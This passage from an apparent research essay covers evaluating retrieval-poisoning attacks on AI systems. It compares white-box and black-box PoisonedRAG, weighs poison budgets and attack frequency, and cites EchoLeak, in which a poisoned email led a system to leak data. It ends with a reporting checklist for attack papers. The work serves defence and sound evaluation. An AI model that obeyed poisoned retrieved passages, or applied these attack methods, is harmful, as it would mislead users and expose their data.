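Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err, supports this advice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that made standard gradient-based attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. New attacks tailored to such defences circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Retrieval defences likewise have to withstand attacks that people will invent after reading about them.

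As *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) explains, an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. But a particular white-box attack can still be weaker than a black-box one. In the CorruptRAG paper, white-box PoisonedRAG did worse than the black-box version, so a defence tested only against the white-box version would not have faced the stronger attack.

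Risk estimates also depend on the poison budget, the number of poisoned passages per question. On HotpotQA, the retrieval-score detector that Dahal and Xiong tested would have looked nearly perfect in a test with one poisoned passage, but it was useless against five.

A forecast needs different information. Suppose that attackers try method $a$ a total of $\lambda_a$ times a year, and that each attempt succeeds with probability $s_a$, which includes getting the text into the corpus. The expected number of successes per year is

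$$\sum_a \lambda_a s_a.$$

A worst-case test looks for the method with the highest $s_a$ and needs no information about $\lambda_a$. If attackers tried a sophisticated method once a year with a 90% success rate and a crude one 500 times a year with a 10% success rate, the crude one would cause about 50 of the 51 expected successes. A defence that stopped only the sophisticated method would barely reduce the number of incidents.

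Something similar may be true in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, cites an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. The comparison with retrieval is imperfect, because outsiders can rarely obtain an intrusion detector's parameters but can download many retrievers. Even so, Thomas Germain's hot-dog article fooled several commercial products without any optimisation.

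Estimating $\lambda_a$ requires looking for past attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset, they found a single such domain when they compared images by appearance, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In the other, they found none, although about 4 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one altered image. Harmless changes are so common that a real attack would be hard to pick out. None of the retrieval-poisoning papers discussed above reports a comparable search of a retrieval corpus.

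Individual cases don't show how often attacks happen either. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability listed in a public register, in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user. The entry is evidence that the attack was possible outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how often anyone used it. Sung and colleagues describe their own test conditions as "stress assumptions, not estimates of real-world attack frequency".

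Even a worst-case test needs a realistic purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticised papers on defences for mostly studying abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. It called on researchers to state attackers' goals, limits and capabilities. A retrieval test that gives the attacker the retriever's parameters but requires the attacker to write gibberish may be difficult for the retriever and still fail to cover an attacker who writes a plausible article.

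### What an attack paper should report

No single paper can measure every term, but a paper can report enough for readers to combine its results with others:

- How the text gets into the corpus, how many times the attacker has to write to it (including during preparation), and how long the text must stay there. If the researchers inserted it themselves, the paper should say so next to the success rate.
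- What the attacker knows about the question, the correct answer, the retriever and the corpus. Partial knowledge of a question is best given as a share of its words.
- The number of poisoned passages per question, the number of questions attacked at once and the share of the corpus that is poisoned. Sung and colleagues also recommend counting questions that retrieve poison written for a different question.
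- The subject of the corpus, how the system splits documents, and how many passages that support the correct answer normally reach the top-k. Thornton argues that earlier evaluations didn't treat the subject as a security variable in its own right.
- Exposure, success once exposed and overall success, each with its denominator.
- The same measurements without an attack, and with a plain false statement as the attack. The second shows how much the new method adds.
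- The scoring rule, the number of uncertain cases and a human check on a random sample of outputs.
- How the researchers chose the questions and target answers, with confidence intervals that allow for questions sharing a corpus.
- The version of the generator, its full prompt and whether it may refuse to answer.
- For a defence, results against attacks designed to defeat it and its effect on ordinary questions.
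- The saved outputs, so that others can score them under a different rule.
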